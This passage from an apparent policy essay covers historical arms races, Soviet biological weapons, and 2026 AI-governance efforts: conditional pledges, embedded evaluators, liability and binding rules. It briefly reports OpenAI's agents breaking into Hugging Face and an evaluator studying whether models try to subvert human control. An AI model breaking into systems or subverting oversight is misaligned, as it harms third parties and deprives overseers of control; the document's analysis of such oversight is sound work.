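The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons but gave nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks.

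The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas give the fullest account in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012). Around 1974, the government set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that worked on germs for military use. Among other things, its scientists tried to make dangerous bacteria resistant to antibiotics, which was close to the work Berg and his colleagues had asked everyone to postpone. Soviet biologists had attended Asilomar. The moratorium's clean record therefore covers only laboratories that published their work.

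Outsiders could learn very little. A factory that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and most Soviet citizens knew no more than foreigners did. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people downwind. They were the first people known to have died from the expanded programme, which was supposed to defend Soviet citizens like them. The government blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues established the airborne cause in 1994 by mapping where the victims had been and which way the wind had blown.

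Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind after touring American sites in 1991 and finding no weapons programme. The belief was convenient for people who wanted to keep working, but the former diplomat Raymond Garthoff suggested in 2000 that American intelligence had also encouraged it by feeding Moscow false reports of a secret American programme, hoping that the Soviets would waste money. If he is right, the deception undid some of the good the United States had done by giving up its own weapons.

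Fear that the United States was cheating can't fully explain the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme. Such a programme is most useful when the rival really has disarmed, so a Soviet official who believed in American restraint could also have favoured cheating. The United States didn't give up much by holding back, because Nixon's advisers thought that nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary. With those incentives, the United States would hold back and the Soviet Union would cheat, whatever the other did.

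### Races against imagined rivals

The French physicists and the Manhattan Project both hurried because of a rival that wasn't racing, and in the 1950s the United States twice made a similar mistake about Soviet weapons. In July 1955, the Soviet air force flew formations of a new heavy bomber over Moscow, apparently sending some of the same aircraft past twice. American intelligence forecast a fleet of many hundreds, and Congress voted extra money for bombers. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the Soviet Union in 1956, showed far fewer. The Soviet Union built fewer than 200 of its two types of heavy bomber in that period, while the United States built 744 B-52s.

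After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts thought in 1958 that he could have 500 intercontinental missiles within about three years. John F. Kennedy made the feared Soviet lead, known as the "missile gap", an issue in his 1960 campaign. By September 1961, American officials had used satellite photographs to cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and later evidence suggested that there were four. Kennedy's government still went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

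Both sides had reasons to prolong the error. Khrushchev wanted to look stronger than he was. The US Air Force, which would get many of the new American missiles, produced the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, produced much lower ones.

An error of this kind can also be self-fulfilling. Suppose two countries want only to match each other, and each overestimates the other's force by 20 percent. If they take turns building, 100 weapons become 120, then 144, and more than 600 after ten turns. Whenever either country checks, it finds that its rival has been building fast. Even if only one of them makes the error, each has more than 240 weapons after ten turns. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had known more about Soviet plans, and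 that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

Better information corrected both mistakes within a few years, because bombers and missile sites are large and kept outdoors. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of its abilities are often unreliable. They also think China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, although an American commission recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach human-level AI first. Their view of China could be wrong or become outdated, since a government can change its aims faster than it can build a bomber fleet. If they are right, an American crash programme meant to beat China could prompt China to start racing.

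### Choosing cases with hindsight

Anyone can pick a few past successes and failures and find a lesson that fits them. Historians also tend to write about races that produced something. A weapon that two governments considered and quietly dropped leaves few records, so these histories can't show how often states hold back.

Hindsight also affects these verdicts. Asilomar looks wise partly because the organisms turned out to be much less dangerous than people had feared, and regulators soon relaxed the rules. If one of them had caused an epidemic in 1980, people might now cite the meeting as an example of scientists regulating themselves too leniently. Joliot looks reckless because the bomb worked. Fermi, who knew as much as anyone, told Szilard early in 1939 that the chance of a chain reaction was perhaps 10 percent. Szilard thought that was high enough to justify secrecy, and he would still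 have thought so if a chain reaction had proved impossible.

Comparisons within a single history are less open to this objection because much stays the same. Many of the same physicists failed to keep fission secret in 1939 but succeeded in 1940, after journal editors began screening papers. The Biological Weapons Convention bound both the United States, where Congress and the press could ask questions, and the Soviet Union, where nobody could. In both comparisons, there was more restraint where others could observe what was being done. But other conditions also differed. France was collapsing by June 1940, and the two superpowers valued biological weapons differently.

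In a fairer test, researchers would sort past races by what people could have known at the start, such as how visible the work was, who would suffer from an accident and how large the prize was, before looking up how each race ended. They would also have to include poorly documented races.

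## Pledges, inspection, liability and common rules

Conditional pledges, inspection, liability and common rules each address a different reason a firm may race. Conditional pledges address its doubt that rivals will hold back, and inspection can reveal progress that rivals have hidden. Liability makes the firm pay for harm that would otherwise fall mostly on strangers, and a common rule can remove the gain from being first. AI companies and governments tried some version of each in 2026. Most of these attempts are only months old, so their terms are easier to judge than their results.

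### Promises that depend on rivals

A conditional pledge is a promise to hold back if, and only if, others do. If two firms are certain to keep such pledges, neither can race while the other holds back, so the only possible outcomes are mutual restraint and mutual racing. In the earlier tables, mutual restraint gives each firm 10 rather than 4 in the stag hunt, and 3 rather than 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, so both firms hold back in either game. The pledges are easier to believe in the stag hunt, because a firm that breaks its promise to a rival that keeps its own loses 3 there but gains 2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

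Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023 committed it to pause if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The replacement argument is a partial defence of the change, since a pause prevents little harm if customers and researchers move to an equally dangerous rival.

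But the new condition concerns the size of Anthropic's lead, so a rival gains nothing under it by slowing down. A promise to pause if every rival paused would reward restraint. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025), OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This clause lets OpenAI become less careful when a rival does, but doesn't commit it to matching a rival that becomes more careful.

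Hassabis and Amodei came closer to a useful pledge in January, when they said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused. But neither said which companies he meant, what would count as a pause, or who would decide that the condition had been met. Treaties settle such questions in writing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, for example, takes effect only after 44 named countries ratify it. The United States and China are among those that haven't, so the treaty isn't in force thirty years later, though nearly every country has stopped testing. A condition that requires everyone to take part gives each participant a veto. A looser condition, such as agreement among the firms that own most of the world's AI computing power, is easier to meet but leaves the others free to race.

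The employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) called on the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. None of them promised to slow down by signing. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In a stag hunt, firms that want to hold back may lack this common knowledge.

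Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". His plan had three steps: outside evaluators inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within days, writing that progress would stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be" (Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*). Elon Musk, whose company makes the Grok models, replied "Dario is right".

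These replies included no speed, date or condition, so nobody could tell whether a firm had broken them. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker restraint than slowing research, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. Its rivals will also find it harder to tell how far ahead it is.

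### Letting outsiders in

Altman, like Amodei, said his company would give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, which was the one promise he made that outsiders could check. These evaluators could shorten the delay before rivals learn that a firm has sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's models of pacing, a shorter delay makes mutual restraint possible in more cases. Evaluators could also warn the public about dangers a firm would rather not discuss.

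Anthropic admitted its first team of outside evaluators in October. The team is from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaking trade secrets. Anthropic's terms therefore seem to have become less restrictive during the negotiations.

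OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as evaluators. Their assignments are narrower than METR's at Anthropic.

| Evaluator | What it studies | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture |
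| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | One training run in the first phase |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI approves which staff they may interview |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks |
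| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo Research, which plans two public reports, negotiated some protection. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, according to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Apollo can publish what it learns from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency". This right is useful because it at least lets readers see where evidence is missing.

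Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but found that the terms fell short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four evaluators can read OpenAI's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. That answer is reasonable for a pilot but would be less so if the terms were the same in a year.

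The time inspectors spend on site also matters. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers investigated for a total of six days. They had so much material that they delegated a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers.

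Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputed this, and it isn't clear from the public record who is right. Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. If he is right about that, the dismissals may have made inspection less effective, whatever the reason for them.

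Both companies choose their evaluators, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, much like the New York garages that could lose drivers by failing their cars. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes a field experiment that tested a possible remedy on pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their auditors, who often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above it. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to pass a factory falsely, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made all three changes together, the result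 doesn't show which mattered most. AI firms could adopt all three by paying into a fund that an outside body controls.

Even a fully independent evaluator may not tell rivals how fast a firm is moving, which is what they most need to know when deciding whether to keep to a slower pace. The announced assignments concern how dangerous the models are and whether the safeguards work. METR works inside both companies, so it could measure the speed of both in the same way and publish the results if both allowed it.

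### Making someone answer for the harm

Inspection can reveal that a firm is endangering the public without giving the firm a reason to stop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by an international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that companies have weak incentives to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Liability, the duty to pay for harm one has caused, can strengthen those incentives, but it is harder to apply to these same kinds of harm.

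Suppose a precaution costs 1 million dollars and lowers the chance of a 500-million-dollar injury by one percentage point. On average it spares the victims 5 million. A firm certain to pay full damages immediately would take the precaution. If victims could trace the injury and win in court only one time in five, the precaution would save the firm 1 million, which is what it costs. If the injury also took ten years to appear, and the firm discounted the future at 15 percent a year, the saving would be worth about 250,000 dollars today, and the firm would skip the precaution.

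Courts could correct for this by raising damages. To make the firm count the whole 5 million, they would have to award about 20 times the cost of the injury, or 10 billion dollars. Large firms could pay that, though judges might think it unfair to the firm that got caught.

No multiple of damages works if the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. In the earlier example, three firms each had 100 at stake and would lose all of it in a catastrophe that cost outsiders 10,000. A court would then have nothing left to take, so even making each firm liable for the full harm it caused would not change its decision to speed up. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. In the worst cases, there might also be no court, or nobody left to sue.

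A firm therefore has to pay before the catastrophe. The law could require it to buy insurance, as American law does for nuclear plants. The owners of those plants also share the cost of a serious accident at any of them, up to a cap, which gives each owner a stake in the others' safety. In a technology race, sharing costs this way would reduce the part of the hazard externality that falls on rivals. It would do less for outsiders if the cap were far below the possible damage. Insurers would also struggle to set a premium for a disaster that has never happened.

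In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes extra damages when a small accident shows that a firm risked a much larger one whose damages it could not have paid. Suppose a firm worth 100 billion dollars took a 1 percent risk of doing a trillion dollars' worth of harm, but caused only a minor accident. The extra damages would equal the expected harm of 10 billion dollars, which the firm could pay. But it would be difficult to prove that the risk was 1 percent rather than 0.01 percent, which would reduce the award to 100 million dollars.

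The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", may test how well the law handles such a case. On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that it endangered the public by testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state's claims rest on its law of public nuisance, which covers dangers to the community at large, and its ban on unfair business practices. Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and to take any profits from the risky practices, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both remedies would help with diffuse and delayed harm, because a court could order them before a catastrophe happens and without individual victims coming forward.

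OpenAI told CBS News, in *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, that all its main competitors had found the same problem and that the state seemed to be targeting it alone. It also said it had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations or the legal theory. But even if the rest of the industry is no safer, that wouldn't show that OpenAI took enough care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 negligence case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm after setting out without working radios. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. A similar principle would be useful in a race where each firm defends its standards by pointing to those of the others.

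Fines and damages fall on the firm, so they may do little to stop responsibility from getting lost inside it. The law can also hold a particular person responsible. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of a national food store chain after inspectors found rats in one of its warehouses. He had told others to deal with the problem, but he had the authority to make sure they did. Since 2016, British banking regulators have required banks to record which senior manager is responsible for each area, and they can punish a manager who fails to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in that area.

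Such a rule might have required one officer at the engineer's firm to approve the labelling software and the removal of the human check together. It would also solve the volunteer's dilemma among colleagues who all know about a fault, since one of them would have the job of acting on it. But the officer must be able to stop a release, or the firm has only decided in advance whom to blame. According to Forbes, the voluntary accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September provides for a board committee. A committee may be better than nobody, but each member can still leave a problem to the others.

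### Rules that bind everyone

Pledges, inspection and liability all leave a firm with a reason to be first. A common rule is the most direct way to remove that reason, because it holds every competitor to the same limit. None of the rules adopted so far limits how fast companies may develop AI.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, promising internal controls and outside safety evaluations. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, but it has had some effect. OpenAI said its assessments "support our commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. Companies may want to keep their promises because the president can hurt them in other ways. But this pressure is unreliable, especially since President Trump has praised the companies'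 executives for their "tremendous self-policing".

The European Union and California have binding laws. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, examine a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a developer up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety plan and report critical incidents to the state. They must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but they don't have to use any. The maximum penalty is 1 million dollars per violation. SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, would have required annual audits. Illinois has also put audit provisions into law.

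European penalties are much larger than Californian ones. A firm with a turnover of 20 billion dollars could face a European fine of 600 million. If it could gain 50 million by breaking a testing rule and had a 10 percent chance of getting caught, the European fine would cost it 60 million on average, enough to deter it. A single Californian penalty would cost it 100,000 dollars on average. The Californian law relies more on publicity and on protecting employees who report dangers, which could matter a good deal in an industry where firms care about their reputations.

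California can also penalise a large developer that breaks its own published safety plan. This makes a voluntary promise enforceable, at least until the firm rewrites it, but also gives the firm a reason to promise less. A legally required minimum avoids that problem because the firm can't lower it. Even so, a firm could comply fully with both the European and the Californian law while developing at full speed. Gan expects agreements that cover only safety controls to have little effect on the pace of development, and the same reasoning applies to these laws.

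In June, Amodei had called for a stronger rule in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, with mandatory tests for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. In September he described several kinds of international agreement. The easiest was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, followed by testing models before release, then a speed limit on AI systems that build their own successors, and finally a slowdown or pause in AI development as a whole. Amodei compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. The comparison suggests that rivals might sign such a limit, but it gives less reason to expect that the limit could be enforced, because satellites can count missile silos but not AI systems. In November, Amodei's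 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for legislation.

The United States and China have agreed on much less. In September they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and promised a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that even their official statements used different names for the technology, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "AI". Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said that if American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese systems by themselves, Washington would need some way, such as this channel, to convince Beijing that it wasn't attacking. The channel's value depends on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, and the governments hadn't made either clear.

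Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He added that the agreement didn't affect their competition for AI supremacy. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the meeting. These talks could stop an accident from turning into a war, and regular contact might correct false beliefs about how fast the other side is moving, but they don't yet give either country a reason to slow down.

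### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the companies asking for rules would benefit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful firms from one country would decide how fast everyone could go.

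A rule can be good whatever its supporters' motives, but the objection does matter for its design. A $20 million audit takes 0.1 percent of revenue from a firm that earns $20 billion and 20 percent from one that earns $100 million, so rules with a high fixed cost protect large firms. A limit on how quickly the most advanced models may improve does the opposite, because it holds back the leaders while others catch up. A limit on everyone's rate of progress would keep firms in their current order. Lawmakers can reduce the unfairness by exempting small developers, as California does with most duties under SB 53, although a small developer can still become dangerous. They can also refuse to let the leading firms write the rules.

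Antitrust law raises a related problem. American law forbids competitors to agree to restrain trade, and a promise to develop products more slowly can look like such an agreement. Regulators have good reason to be suspicious of these promises. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce air pollution, alleging that they had agreed not to compete to introduce it first. The companies settled without admitting guilt. If the accusation was right, their agreement ended a race and left the public breathing dirtier air.

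Good intentions may not protect an agreement from antitrust law either. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap work would lead to unsafe buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court refused to consider that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI firms could probably agree on a testing standard more easily than on a slower pace. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination "are legally challenging, and will require government support", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He suggested the government could exempt the firms. Gomez replied that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" must not write the rules for such an important technology.

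Both have a point, but an exemption isn't the only option. Firms may jointly ask the government for a law, and a government limit needs no agreement among them. Altman said OpenAI didn't have to wait for an exemption or a law before working on safety. That is true of its own precautions and of admitting evaluators, but it helps less with a mutual slowdown, which depends on knowing that rivals will join.

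The most politically powerful objection is that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump answered the proposal by saying "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei argues that going from extremely fast to only somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage". That depends on the size of the lead. If China were a year behind and kept going at full speed, American firms would lose their lead after four years at three-quarters of their present pace, or after two years at half pace. Either way, each year of delay in their own progress would shorten the lead by a year, so the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain for safety research would use up the whole lead unless China slowed as well.

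He would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and preventing the theft of American models. This is a serious reply to American critics, but it makes the plan harder for Beijing to accept. Alberto reports that China dismissed the plan as a "Cold War playbook", and he quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The charge has some basis, since the plan openly aims to keep China behind. On 16 November, two days before the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions again.

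Chip restrictions and a mutual slowdown can be compatible. If the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, the restrictions may protect the United States while there is no agreement, and an offer to ease them could be part of one. China would then benefit from holding back and could lose that benefit by cheating. China would probably also want American companies to accept the same inspections that the United States asked of Chinese ones. Trump has said that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. But Chan also suggests that Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk. If so, negotiating may be harder once the race is close, when each government would have the most to fear from the other.
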